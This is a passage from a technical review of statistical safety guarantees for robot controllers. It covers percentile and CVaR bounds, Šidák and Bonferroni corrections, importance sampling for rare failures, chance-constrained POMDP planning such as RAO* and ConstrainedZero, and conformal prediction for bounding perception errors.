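With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, $e$ is 0.039, so $J_{\max}$ gets 77% of the weight in the CVaR bound for the worst 5% of runs. If the worst possible cost is 50, a robot with a cost of zero in all 1,000 runs still gets a bound of about 39. With fewer than 600 runs, the formula gives nothing better than $J_{\max}$, whereas the percentile bound needs only 59 runs. One remedy is to cap the cost at a chosen value, as Vincent and colleagues did in their simulations. But the average then leaves out any cost above the cap, and counting disasters in full was the main reason to prefer the CVaR.

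### Checks in simulation

Vincent and colleagues tested the percentile bound on a simulated running robot, bounding the 70th percentile of the cost ($\tau = 0.7$) with 100 runs per bound and $\delta = 0.2$. With these settings, the bound is the 75th-lowest of the 100 costs. If the costs vary continuously, theory predicts that the bound falls below the true percentile in about 16% of batches, close to the 20% that $\delta$ allows. They tested the bounds on the mean, the CVaR and the failure probability in the same way on walking and swimming robots, taking the true values from 10,000 further runs. These bounds also held at least as often as promised. The percentile and failure-probability bounds were close to the true values, while the mean and CVaR bounds were somewhat loose. This looseness is expected for the CVaR, because with 100 runs its bound puts about 30% of the weight on the assumed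 worst cost.

They also checked the accept-or-reject decision on 20 random action sequences for a four-legged robot. Each sequence had to keep the robot's body at a safe height in at least 70% of runs, and each test used ten runs at 80% confidence. By the binomial formula, the test accepts a sequence if at most one of the ten runs fails. A sequence that fails in 30% of runs passes this test 15% of the time. The measured acceptance rates agreed closely with the theory. Such a short test also rejects about a quarter of the sequences that fail in only 10% of runs.

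In all of these checks, the robots carried out action sequences fixed in advance rather than using a neural network that reacts to what it observes. Only the starting position was random. This matters little for the validity of the bounds, because the proofs hold for any controller. But the checks provide no evidence on whether 59 runs of a real learned controller are independent or resemble its runs in service.

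### Choosing the best of several controllers

Engineers usually train and test several controllers, perhaps with different settings, and keep the one with the best test result, which makes that result too optimistic. Vincent and colleagues illustrate the problem with 100 identical controllers, each tested on a separate set of runs. The bounds differ only by chance, so choosing the lowest one means choosing the luckiest set of runs.

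Suppose ten controllers each fail in slightly more than 5% of runs, and each has a 5% chance of passing its test anyway. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. To restore the intended confidence, each test has to use a smaller error rate. With $m$ candidates tested on separate runs, all $m$ bounds hold together with probability $(1-\delta')^m$ if each has an error rate of exactly $\delta'$. Setting this equal to $1-\delta$ gives the Šidák correction,

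$$\delta' = 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For ten candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, $\delta'$ is 0.0051. A 5% limit then requires $\ln(0.0051)/\ln(0.95)$, rounded up to 103, runs without a failure for each candidate, instead of 59. The number per candidate grows slowly, to 148 for a hundred candidates, but the total rises from 1,030 to 14,800. If all candidates face the same set of simulated conditions, their results are not independent and the engineer has to use the slightly stricter Bonferroni correction, $\delta' = \delta/m$, which requires 104 runs each for ten candidates.

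Vincent and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They compared 20 plans, using 30 runs of each and the same $\delta$ and $\tau$ as before, and repeated the whole comparison 500 times. Without the correction, the bound for the winning plan was wrong more often than the permitted one time in five. The correction brought the error rate within that limit by moving the bound from the 24th-lowest to the 27th-lowest of each plan's 30 costs.

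A team can often get by with fewer runs if it chooses one controller by any method it likes and then tests only that controller on 59 new runs. The result needs no correction because the new runs played no part in the choice. If that controller fails and the team tests its second choice, a correction is needed again, because more than one controller has had a chance to pass. Runs from training can't be counted for the same reason, since training searches a huge number of candidates for one that does well on those runs.

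A single controller that has to meet several limits, such as 5% at one threshold and 0.1% at a higher one, needs no correction for multiple testing if it must pass the test for every limit. If it violates one of the limits, it passes the test for that limit with probability at most $\delta$, so the probability that it is approved is also at most $\delta$.

### Failures too rare to wait for

For a limit of one failure in a million runs, 95% confidence takes about three million runs without a failure. Estimating a failure probability $p$ near that level takes even more. The standard error of the measured rate, as a share of the true rate, is

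$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}},$$

which is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen. A relative standard error of 10% needs about 100 failures, and at $p = 10^{-6}$ that means $10^8$ runs. At one run per second, this would take over three years.

Most of these runs would have to be simulated. The European Commission's rules for approving automated driving systems include criteria for assessing manufacturers' results from simulated tests.

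Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, such as the floor's friction, the movements of people and the noise in each sensor. Let $\mu(x)$ be its probability density in service and $\nu(x)$ the density used in simulation, called the proposal. Each simulated run receives the weight

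$$w(x) = \frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)},$$

and the estimate of the failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the number of all runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}.$$

The estimate is right on average because failures that are ten times as common in simulation as in service count a tenth as much. This works only if the simulation can produce every kind of run that can fail in service.

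Suppose the robot fails only if a person steps out from behind a shelf while the camera drops a frame. In service, the two events are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand per run, so the failure probability is one in a million. In simulation, the engineer gives each a probability of one half. On average, a quarter of the runs then fail, each with a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million, so the mean estimate is a quarter of that, one in a million. The engineer needs 300 runs instead of $10^8$ for a relative error of 10%.

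The saving is so large because the engineer already knew how the robot fails. Suppose a run also fails if a battery connector slips, which has a probability of three in a million per run. The true failure probability is now four in a million. The engineer doesn't know about the connector, so leaves its probability unchanged in the simulation. A batch of 300 runs contains no slip 99.9% of the time, so nearly every batch gives an estimate near one in a million, which is 75% too low. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because other batches almost always give a similar estimate.

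The estimate is still unbiased, because rare overshoots bring its average up to the true value. Once in several thousand batches, a slip occurs in a run with neither of the other events. That run has a weight of almost 4, so the estimate jumps to over 1%. An engineer who runs the experiment a few times is unlikely to see one of these overshoots. If the simulator leaves out the connector, the estimate is too low even on average.

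### Learned proposals

Engineers usually have to find the dangerous conditions by computer search. The cross-entropy method starts with the ordinary distribution of conditions and simulates a batch of runs. It keeps the runs that came closest to failing, perhaps the worst 20%, and fits a new proposal to their weighted conditions. It then simulates from the new proposal and repeats until the proposal produces failures. The method requires a measure of how close a run came to failing, such as the smallest distance between the robot and a person.

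When the conditions have only a few dimensions, such searches can work very well. In *Gradient-Free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation*, Eshra and Papakonstantinou (2025) first search widely for failures, then draw more samples starting from those they find. On one test function with several separate failure regions, they estimated a probability of $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ from about 3,400 evaluations, with a relative error of 18%. On another, with a probability of $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$, they reached a 12% error with about 3,200 evaluations, where plain simulation would need over a billion. Two established methods used at least twice as many evaluations on this second function, and their relative errors exceeded 200%. But both functions were formulas with only two random inputs, which a search can cover fairly thoroughly. A driving or flight simulation may have hundreds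 of random inputs.

Errors in the weights can become large when there are many inputs. If the inputs are independent, a run's weight is a product of one factor per input, so small errors multiply. If each of 200 factors is 5% too low, the product is too low by a factor of nearly 30,000. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compares two kinds of proposal on problems with 40 to 202 random inputs. The usual kind is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, each with a full set of correlations between inputs. The new kind restricts the correlations to a few directions, which leaves far fewer numbers to fit.

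Four of their five problems were mathematical test cases with failure rates just under 0.1%. With 30,000 runs, estimates from the restricted proposals were on average within 2.4% of the true rate, with a spread of 2 to 3% between repeats. Plain simulation with the same number of runs has a relative error of about 19%. The cross-entropy method with the usual proposals gave estimates more than 99% too low on all five problems.

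The fifth problem was a simulated F-16 fighter in a dive, with a system that takes over to avoid hitting the ground. Sensor drift could make the aircraft stall or hit the ground, and about 0.06% of runs failed. The usual proposals found stalls but no ground collisions. Fifty repeats of the cross-entropy method gave nearly identical estimates that were 99.9% too low, so comparing repeats would not have revealed the error. The missed collisions may not explain the whole error, since badly fitted weights can also make an estimate too low. The restricted proposals found both kinds of failure, but their estimates were still 49% too low on average and varied widely between repeats.

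On the F-16, ordinary simulation would have done better than the failed search, which used about 109,000 runs on average. That many ordinary runs would have contained about 66 failures and given the failure rate to within about 12%. Even 10,000 ordinary runs would have exposed the error, because they would have contained six failures on average, while the search's estimate implied almost none. This check takes little compute and seems worth doing whenever possible, but it can't help with a failure mode that occurs once in ten million runs.

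A different method failed in a similar way. In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) trained a model that maps the outcomes of simulated runs to a simple bell-shaped distribution, where failures are easier to search for. Their estimates were only 4% too low on a simulated racing car, but 61.5% too low on another F-16 problem with a failure rate of 0.43%, even though the spread over 20 repeats was only 0.1 percentage points. The search used 300,000 samples, while at this failure rate plain simulation needs about 23,000 runs for a 10% error. The million runs used to train the model would already have contained about 4,300 failures. On a small wheeled robot, the estimates were 48% too high, probably because the method draws an ellipsoid around known failures and counts everything inside it as a failure.

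### A guarantee for weighted runs

An estimate from importance sampling needs its own confidence bound, because weighted failures don't follow a binomial distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one. They draw a fraction $\lambda$ of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\lambda)$. If $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the failure probability is at most

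$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2 \hat V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7 W \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

A good proposal makes $\hat V$ small, which shrinks the middle term.

One test of the bound used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights, with a million runs, $\lambda = 0.15$ and an error rate $\delta$ of one in a million. The true failure rate was about 1.37%, and the bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial formula with plain simulation. The improvement is small, and some of it may be luck or rounding, because even a perfect proposal gives about 1.39% by the same formula. The improvement was clearer in a car-braking problem with a failure rate of 0.85%, where the gap between the bound and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for plain simulation.

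Both failure rates are far above one in a million. For very rare failures, the last term limits how small the bound can be. At 95% confidence and $\lambda = 0.15$, this term is about $10/n$, however good the proposal is. Certifying a limit of one in a million would therefore take at least ten million runs, whereas plain simulation needs three million if none fails.

A better formula could reduce the ten million, but not by much. Suppose the proposal never produces a failure mode that has probability $r$. Only the ordinary runs can find it, and they make up a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the total, so all $n$ runs miss it with probability $(1-(1-\lambda)r)^n$. To reduce this to 5% with $\lambda = 0.15$, the engineer needs about $3.5/r$ runs, slightly more than plain simulation needs. The reduction from $10^8$ runs to 300 in the warehouse example came entirely from assuming that the engineer knew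 every way the robot could fail. Without such an assumption, ruling out an unknown one-in-a-million failure still takes millions of runs.

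## What can be promised when the controller cannot see the full state?

Suppose that on 5% of the warehouse robot's trips, the floor has a thin film of oil that the camera can't detect. The robot fails on 40% of the trips with oil, usually by sliding into a shelf, and on 1% of the others. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0295,$$

or 2.95%, which is within a 5% limit. A test of 1,000 trips, which allows 38 failures at 95% confidence, would pass this robot about 95% of the time.

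Then the warehouse gets an old forklift that leaks, and oil becomes four times as common. The failure rate rises to $0.20 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.01$, or 8.8%. The robot and its failure rates on oily and dry floors haven't changed. The images haven't changed either, so a program that checks them for unusual scenes would detect nothing. The only sign is the increase in failures, from 30 to about 88 in 1,000 trips. The robot would exceed its limit even if oil were present on only 10.3% of trips, slightly more than twice as often as before.

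### Marginal and conditional guarantees

The test supports a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all situations in the proportions that occurred during testing. A conditional guarantee holds separately for each specified group of situations. If the robot failed on at most 5% of oily trips and at most 5% of dry ones, its overall failure rate could not exceed 5%, whatever the mix of trips, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the two rates. Only a change within a group, such as thicker oil, could push the overall rate above 5%.

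To test for this, the engineers need to know the condition of the floor, even though the robot can't observe it. They could spread oil themselves and require 59 trips without a failure on the oily floor and another 59 on a dry one. The robot in the example would have almost no chance of passing on oil. But the engineers can only test conditions they have thought of.

Conditioning on what the robot sees would not help here. Because the images are the same with and without oil, the failure rate given any image is 2.95% before the forklift arrives and 8.8% afterwards. In other cases the images carry information, but camera images almost never repeat, so there would be at most one test run from which to estimate the failure rate for each image.

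No method can give a useful guarantee for every single image without assumptions about the distribution. Suppose an engineer wants to use 1,000 test runs to compute an upper bound on the failure probability for each starting image, and wants the bound for any given image to be correct with 95% confidence whatever the distribution of runs. Suppose also that one robot never fails, and a second behaves the same way except that it always fails on a chosen image and a group of images so similar to it that the whole group accounts for one run in 100,000. A 1,000-run test of the second robot contains no image from the group 99% of the time, and the results then look exactly like the first robot's. A valid bound for the second robot has to be 100% on the chosen image in at least 95% of tests, so the first robot must also get a bound of 100% on that image in at least 94% of tests, although it never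 fails. The same argument applies to every other image.

Vladimir Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues, proved the corresponding result for conformal prediction, a method that uses ranked errors on held-out data to build sets that contain the true value with a chosen probability. If the observations vary continuously and the true value is an unbounded number, a method that guarantees this probability at every observation, for every distribution, must return sets of infinite average size.

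Engineers have three options, all limited. First, they can fix a short list of groups in advance and test each one, as with the oil. Second, they can protect every group above a minimum size without listing the groups. If a group makes up at least a tenth of all runs, its failure rate is at most ten times the overall rate, so an overall limit of 0.5% guarantees a limit of 5% in every such group. Demonstrating the lower limit takes 598 runs without a failure instead of 59, and the guarantee still leaves out the oily trips, which make up only a twentieth of runs. Barber and colleagues showed that, for prediction sets, hardly anything beats this crude method unless the choice of groups is restricted. Third, engineers can assume that similar images have similar failure rates, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption.

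### The floor under the outage probability

Missing information also limits how good any controller can be. Suppose the robot must choose between two aisles, exactly one of which is oily, and it always fails if it enters the oily one. The left aisle is oily on 30% of trips and the right aisle on 70%. A robot that cannot tell which aisle is oily on a given trip does best by always going left, and it fails on 30% of trips. More training cannot lower that rate, and choosing by coin toss would raise it to 50%.

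For a single decision, the lowest achievable outage probability is

$$\sum_o \min_a \sum_s P(s)\,P(o \mid s)\,f(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the hidden state, $o$ the observation, $a$ the action, and $f(s,a)$ the probability of failing if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The minimum is inside the sum over observations because the robot can choose a different action for each observation, but not for each hidden state. If every state produces the same observations with the same probabilities, the formula gives the failure rate of the best blind choice.

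Now give the robot an infrared sensor that names the oily aisle correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors:

| Sensor readings used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest outage probability | 30% | 10% | 6.4% | 2.8% |

A controller that acts only on the latest reading can't get below 10% however often it measures, but one that stores three readings can meet a 5% limit if the errors are independent. If a smear on the lens causes the errors, the second and third readings repeat the first, and the robot stays at 10% unless it moves to another viewpoint or uses another sensor.

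Extra readings take time, so a planner has to weigh them against the rest of the task. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) does this by making observation an action. Its simulated kitchen robot can spend a step looking at a neighbouring cell before moving there, and the planner's model includes how often a look misses an obstacle or reports one that isn't there.

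### Beliefs and execution risk

A planner can use the whole history without storing it, because the belief contains everything in the history that bears on the current state. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum accounts for where the action may have led, the factor in front accounts for the observation, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. In the aisle example, the belief that the left aisle is oily starts at 30%. One reading of "left" raises it to $0.27/(0.27+0.07)$, or 79%, and a second raises it to 97%.

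The goal in a chance-constrained POMDP is to find the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose probability of ever failing is at most $\varepsilon$. This probability is called the execution risk and is computed from the belief. A limit on a total accumulated over a run also fits this form. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) adds the time and the running total to the state, and counts a final state as a failure if its total is on the wrong side of the threshold. For the warehouse robot, the state would include the number of objects hit so far. The paper's solution assumes that the controller can observe this total, which would be false for a robot that doesn't notice every collision.

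Execution risk obeys a recursion. Let $p$ be the probability of failing at the current step. Then

$$r(b) = p + (1-p)\sum_o P(o \mid \text{no failure})\; r(b_o),$$

where $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$, given that the robot has not failed. The condition matters because survival is itself evidence. Suppose the floor is oily with probability 5%, the robot has to turn two corners, and on oil it always slides at the first one. Its risk at the first corner is 5%. If it gets round, the floor must be dry, and the risk at the second corner is zero. The execution risk is therefore 5%. A planner that treated the two corners as independent would get $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.75%.

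Computing the risk correctly means carrying forward only the part of the belief in which the robot has survived. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that this complicates the algorithms, because the planner needs one distribution of future observations for the risk and another for the reward.

### A limit at the start or at every belief

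A limit on the execution risk at the start of a run applies to the average risk over everything the robot might observe later. A 5% limit therefore allows a 50% risk of failure after an observation that occurs in a tenth of runs, provided the risk after every other observation is zero.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the strange behaviour that can result. A rover has to drive through one of two cave tunnels. Rocks in a tunnel do 10 units of damage to its wheels, and the expected damage may be at most 5. Tunnel B is certainly clear, and tunnel A is rocky with probability one half. At the entrance to tunnel A, the rover gets a reading that is correct 80% of the time. If the reading indicates rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A rises to 8. The optimal plan still sends the rover into A, where the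 reward is higher, even though tunnel B is available. The plan meets the limit because the damage averaged over both possible readings is 5.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". It comes from how the problem is stated, so a better algorithm would not remove it. It also makes replanning inconsistent. If the rover solved the problem again after the bad reading, with the same limit of 5, it would switch to tunnel B, but it would have earned more by heading there from the start.

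Ho and colleagues require the limit to hold after every possible history. At each belief, the expected cost of the steps already taken plus the expected cost of the remaining steps must not exceed the original limit. Dynamic programming then works again, and if any controller meets the limits, some optimal one doesn't need to randomise. In their tests, rewards were competitive with those under the ordinary constraint. They limit the mean cost, but the argument also applies to failure probabilities if the first failure in a run costs 1 and everything else costs 0.

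Wang and colleagues also impose limits at every belief, in a way that seems harder to defend. Their kitchen robot can pick up a cup with either hand, with a 10% chance of hitting the shelf each way. The probability of a collision must stay below 20%, and the probability of ending up with the cup in hand must be above 80%. The left hand is slightly more likely to succeed. But if the robot uses it and then sees no cup in its hand, the belief gives a 28% probability of a collision and only a 72% probability of success. Wang and colleagues therefore reject the left hand, although its collision risk before the attempt is well within the limit.

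Unfortunately, better sensors make this rule stricter. If the robot had a perfect collision sensor, its belief after any collision would assign 100% probability to a collision, so the rule would forbid every action with any chance of one. Ho and colleagues avoid this by calculating each step's cost from the belief at the time of the action and not revising it after later observations.

Zhitnikov and Indelman require that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over future observations, every belief along a run assigns at least a set probability to safe states. Suppose one plan leaves a 5% collision risk whatever the robot sees, while another leads to a certain collision after 5% of observations and to none after the rest. An ordinary chance constraint treats the plans as equal because both have a 5% collision risk overall. If each belief must assign at least 90% probability to safe states,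 the first plan always meets the requirement, while the second violates it in 5% of runs.

### Searching the tree of beliefs

Finding the best controller for a chance-constrained POMDP is NP-hard. If runs have no maximum length, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some controller reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Practical methods therefore limit the number of steps and consider only beliefs reachable from the starting one. Even this set can be enormous. Wang and colleagues estimate that their kitchen robot has about $10^{21}$ possible plans over 20 steps. Their solver checked only about 120 of them in the largest test, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles.

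Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) developed a search algorithm called RAO* for this problem and tested it on power supply restoration and autonomous science agents. RAO* builds a tree that starts at the initial belief and branches on each action and observation. For each unexplored belief, it uses two optimistic estimates, one that never understates the achievable reward and one that never overstates the risk. It finds the best policy under the current estimates, explores further along that policy, and passes the improved estimates back up the tree. It removes an action as soon as even the optimistic estimate of its risk is too high. The search ends when the best policy contains no unexplored beliefs.

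Zhitnikov and Indelman describe RAO* as enforcing the chance constraint from every non-final belief in the tree, which partly corrects the averaging over observations. They note that an action can pass the removal test and still be too risky, so RAO* has to check the remaining actions again. Their own test removes exactly the actions that violate their two-limit constraint. In simulations, it made planning much faster without changing the number of collisions.

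The optimistic risk estimates are dangerous if the search stops early, as it may have to on a moving robot. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with a risk limit of two thirds. RAO* has not yet explored one of the states, so it uses a risk of zero for that state and estimates the total risk at 25%, when the true risk of its current policy is 75%. Their own algorithm starts with an upper bound of 100% on the risk and lowers it as the search finds ways to meet the threshold. They also note that RAO* considers only controllers that don't randomise, whose expected reward can be arbitrarily worse than that of the best randomised one.

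A planner can also save time by simplifying its assumptions about what the robot will observe. Huang and colleagues discuss two such assumptions. The planner can assume that it will receive no more observations, which keeps the robot within the limit but makes it very cautious. Or it can assume that it will always receive the most likely observation, which is faster than a full search but optimistic, so the robot can break the limit.

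### ConstrainedZero

RAO* works with finite lists of states, actions and observations. Moss and colleagues designed ConstrainedZero for larger problems with continuous states, where a neural network replaces much of the search. The network takes a summary of the belief, usually the mean and standard deviation of each state variable, and estimates the future reward, suggests actions, and predicts the probability of failure. It learns from simulated runs. To train the failure prediction, every belief in a failed run up to the failure gets the label 1. With this summary, two beliefs with the same means and standard deviations get the same predicted failure probability, even if one gives a dangerous state a much higher probability.

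During a run, ConstrainedZero simulates futures from the current belief and uses the network to evaluate the belief where each simulation stops. It combines the failure probability $p$ of a step with the predicted later failure probability $p'$ as $p + (1-p)p'$, which treats the two failures as independent. It can also give later failures less weight. An action's estimated risk is the average of this combined probability over all simulations that took that action.

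The search may only choose actions whose estimated risk is at or below a threshold $\Delta$. With a fixed threshold, there may be no such action. ConstrainedZero therefore starts at $\Delta = \varepsilon$ and adjusts the threshold each time it updates an action's estimated risk $F$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \begin{cases} \Delta + \eta(1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } F > \Delta, \\ \Delta - \eta\,\varepsilon & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

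where $\eta$ is a small step size. It keeps $\Delta$ between the lowest and highest risk among the actions tried, so at least one action is always available. If the target is 1% and the only two actions have estimated risks of 3% and 8%, the threshold rises to at least 3%. When the search chooses an action, it never uses a threshold below $\varepsilon$, so the adjustment can loosen the limit but not tighten it.

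The update rule comes from adaptive conformal inference, whose convergence guarantee concerns how often the risk estimates exceed the threshold. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, each increase in the threshold is 99 times as large as each decrease, so it settles where about 1% of the estimates exceed it. This does not imply that at most 1% of runs fail. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment can cause deviations from the target, and they rely on experiments to show that the method reaches it.

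They used three simulated tasks. In LightDark, a robot on a line has to stop within one unit of the origin, but its position readings are accurate only near a light ten units away. It has to move away from the goal to find out where it is, and stopping in the wrong place counts as a failure. In the second task, an aircraft climbs or descends to avoid another aircraft, and fails if the two come too close. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide into underground rock whose shape is uncertain, and any leak is a failure. The table gives the failure rates over 100 runs, along with the Clopper-Pearson upper bounds that they imply:

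| Task | Target | ConstrainedZero | Upper bound at 95% confidence | With a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 4.7% | 66% |
| Aircraft | 1% | 0% | 3.0% | 3% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 10.2% | 69% |

The measured rates match the targets, but 100 runs are too few to show that the controllers meet them; a 1% limit needs at least 299. The comparison with the fixed threshold is much clearer. The 66% and 69% probably arose because the search had no sensible way to choose once every action exceeded the threshold. In LightDark, ConstrainedZero also achieved a better trade-off between reward and failure rate than a similar planner that subtracted a failure penalty, which Moss and colleagues varied from 10 to 1,000.

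The learned failure predictor was not reliable by itself. When the controller looked one step ahead and used only this predictor, it failed in 80% of LightDark runs. At carbon storage, it never failed but also earned nothing. Without any search, the network's suggested actions did nearly as well as the full method, with failure rates of 1%, 0% and 6%.

### When the model behind the belief is wrong

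The main objection to all these methods is that errors in the model that produces the belief carry over to the risk computed from it. ConstrainedZero's experiments don't test for this, because they used the planner's own model as the simulator. If 5% of floors are oily in the warehouse robot's model but 20% are in reality, the robot will compute a risk of 2.95% and fail on 8.8% of trips.

Errors in the sensor model can do more damage. Suppose the robot choosing between aisles gets three readings of "left", and its model treats the errors as independent. It computes a 99.7% probability that the left aisle is oily and a 0.3% risk of failure in the right one, so it has no reason to take another reading. If a smear on the lens makes all three readings the same, they carry only as much information as one. The correct probability that the left aisle is oily is then 79%, and the risk of going right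 is about 21%.

Huang and colleagues address the objection by assuming that engineers have learned and validated the models separately. This divides the work clearly, but the risk limit then depends on the validation. For a learned camera system, the validation has to cover perception errors, which can vary with the scene.

Other methods plan for a range of models. *An Efficient Risk Aware Branch MPC for Automated Driving* notes that predicted probabilities of other drivers' behaviour are often inaccurate, and chooses the plan that does best under the worst probabilities in an ambiguity set. If the warehouse engineers believed that between 5% and 20% of floors were oily, such a planner would use 20%. Such a guarantee covers errors only up to the assumed size of the set.

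Recent work on cautious planning uses the CVaR. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) builds it into the value of future beliefs. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies it only to uncertainty about the current state. It judges each action by its average cost over the worst fraction of the belief, because an action can have a low expected cost even when a significant part of the belief lies on states where its cost would be very high. Existing planners can use this method by changing only the cost calculation. The method changes the objective but sets no limit on failures, so it doesn't guarantee any particular outage probability.

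Averaging over the worst quarter of a belief gives some protection against a wrong belief, because it is the same as letting an opponent multiply the probability of any state by up to four. In the oil example, the robot's failure probability is 40% on oil and 1% elsewhere. The worst quarter of the belief consists of the 5% with oil and 20% without, and its average failure probability is 8.8%, the same as the overall failure rate if oil became four times as common. But if the model leaves out oil altogether, the averaging gives no protection against it, because multiplying a probability of zero by four still gives zero.

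Failures caused by oil would be included in the failure count from test runs of the finished robot, even if nobody had thought of oil. Bounds computed from such runs apply to the sensors, the belief and the planner as a single controller, so they hold even if the belief is badly wrong. However, they are marginal guarantees, and a robot that passed before the forklift started leaking would still fail on 8.8% of its trips afterwards.

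## Can errors in learned perception be bounded well enough to keep a controller safe?

To update a belief, a planner needs to know how probable each observation is in every state. For a camera, it would need the probability of every possible image of the warehouse from every position, and nobody can write down such a model. Many learned controllers therefore don't use a belief. A neural network estimates the relevant part of the state, such as the distance to the nearest shelf, from each image, and the controller acts as if the estimate were right.

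A reliable bound on the network's error would let the controller add a large enough safety margin. If the estimated distance is never off by more than 10 cm, the robot can stay 10 cm farther from the shelves. Counting failures in test runs can show whether the robot meets its outage limit, but it doesn't show how large the margin needs to be.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives such a bound from the network's past errors, without a model of the images. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control. They concentrate on the split version, in which engineers train the network on some of the images whose true values they know and keep the rest, the calibration set, for measuring errors. With $K$ calibration images, the procedure has four steps:

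1. Run the network on each calibration image and record the error, for example the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
2. Sort the errors from lowest to highest.
3. Choose $\delta$, the acceptable probability that the true value lies outside the set, and let $C$ be the error with rank $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$.
4. For a new image, return every value within $C$ of the network's estimate.

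Suppose the errors on nine calibration images are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 cm, and the engineers accept $\delta$ = 20%. The rank is $\lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so $C$ is 9 cm. If the network estimates 120 cm for a new image, the set runs from 111 to 129 cm. It contains the true distance with probability at least 80%.

The proof assumes that the unknown error on the new image and the nine old errors are exchangeable, which means that every order of the ten is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it is among the eight lowest with probability 80%. In exactly those cases, it is no higher than the eighth-lowest old error. The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy, but an inaccurate network produces a wide set.

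Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The network's training images are not exchangeable with new ones, because networks usually make smaller errors on images they have trained on. Nine frames from one trip are not exchangeable with an image from tomorrow's trip, and a change of lighting after calibration also breaks exchangeability.

If the rank is above $K$, the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ images, which is 19 for $\delta$ = 5%. Bounding a 95th percentile with 95% confidence takes 59 runs. The conformal bound needs fewer samples because its guarantee is weaker. Its 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 19 images, $C$ is the highest error, and in 38% of calibration sets ($0.95^{19}$) the highest error is below the true 95th percentile. Engineers who will rely on one calibration set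 for years may want a separate confidence level, and Lindemann and colleagues give versions that add one by raising the rank.

### From a set of states to a safe action

The simplest way to use the bound is as a safety margin. In an example by Lindemann and colleagues, a simulated robot must pass within 0.6 units of two places with 95% probability, but their positions come only from noisy sensor readings. They calibrate on the larger of the two sensor errors, so that one bound $C$ covers both. The planner aims to pass within $0.6 - C$ of the measured positions, so the robot passes within 0.6 of the true positions if neither reading is off by more than $C$. Over 500 repetitions, the bound held in 96.3% of cases with 100 calibration samples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. Chance easily explains the differences from 95%.

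When a controller chooses from a short list of actions, a shield can block the dangerous ones. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft can steer left, steer right or go straight. The network assigns each image to one of 15 states, which combine five positions with three headings, and conformal prediction extends this to a set of states.

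The method first computes a shield for an aircraft that always knows its state. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within a few steps if the aircraft takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards acts as safely as possible. This shield permits the action if $\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda$. The conformal shield permits an action only if $\sigma(s,a) \le \lambda$ for every state $s$ in the set. If the set contains "left edge" and "centre", the conformal shield blocks steering left, because that may be safe from the centre but isn't safe from the left edge. If it permits no action, the aircraft is stuck and has to stop or call for help.

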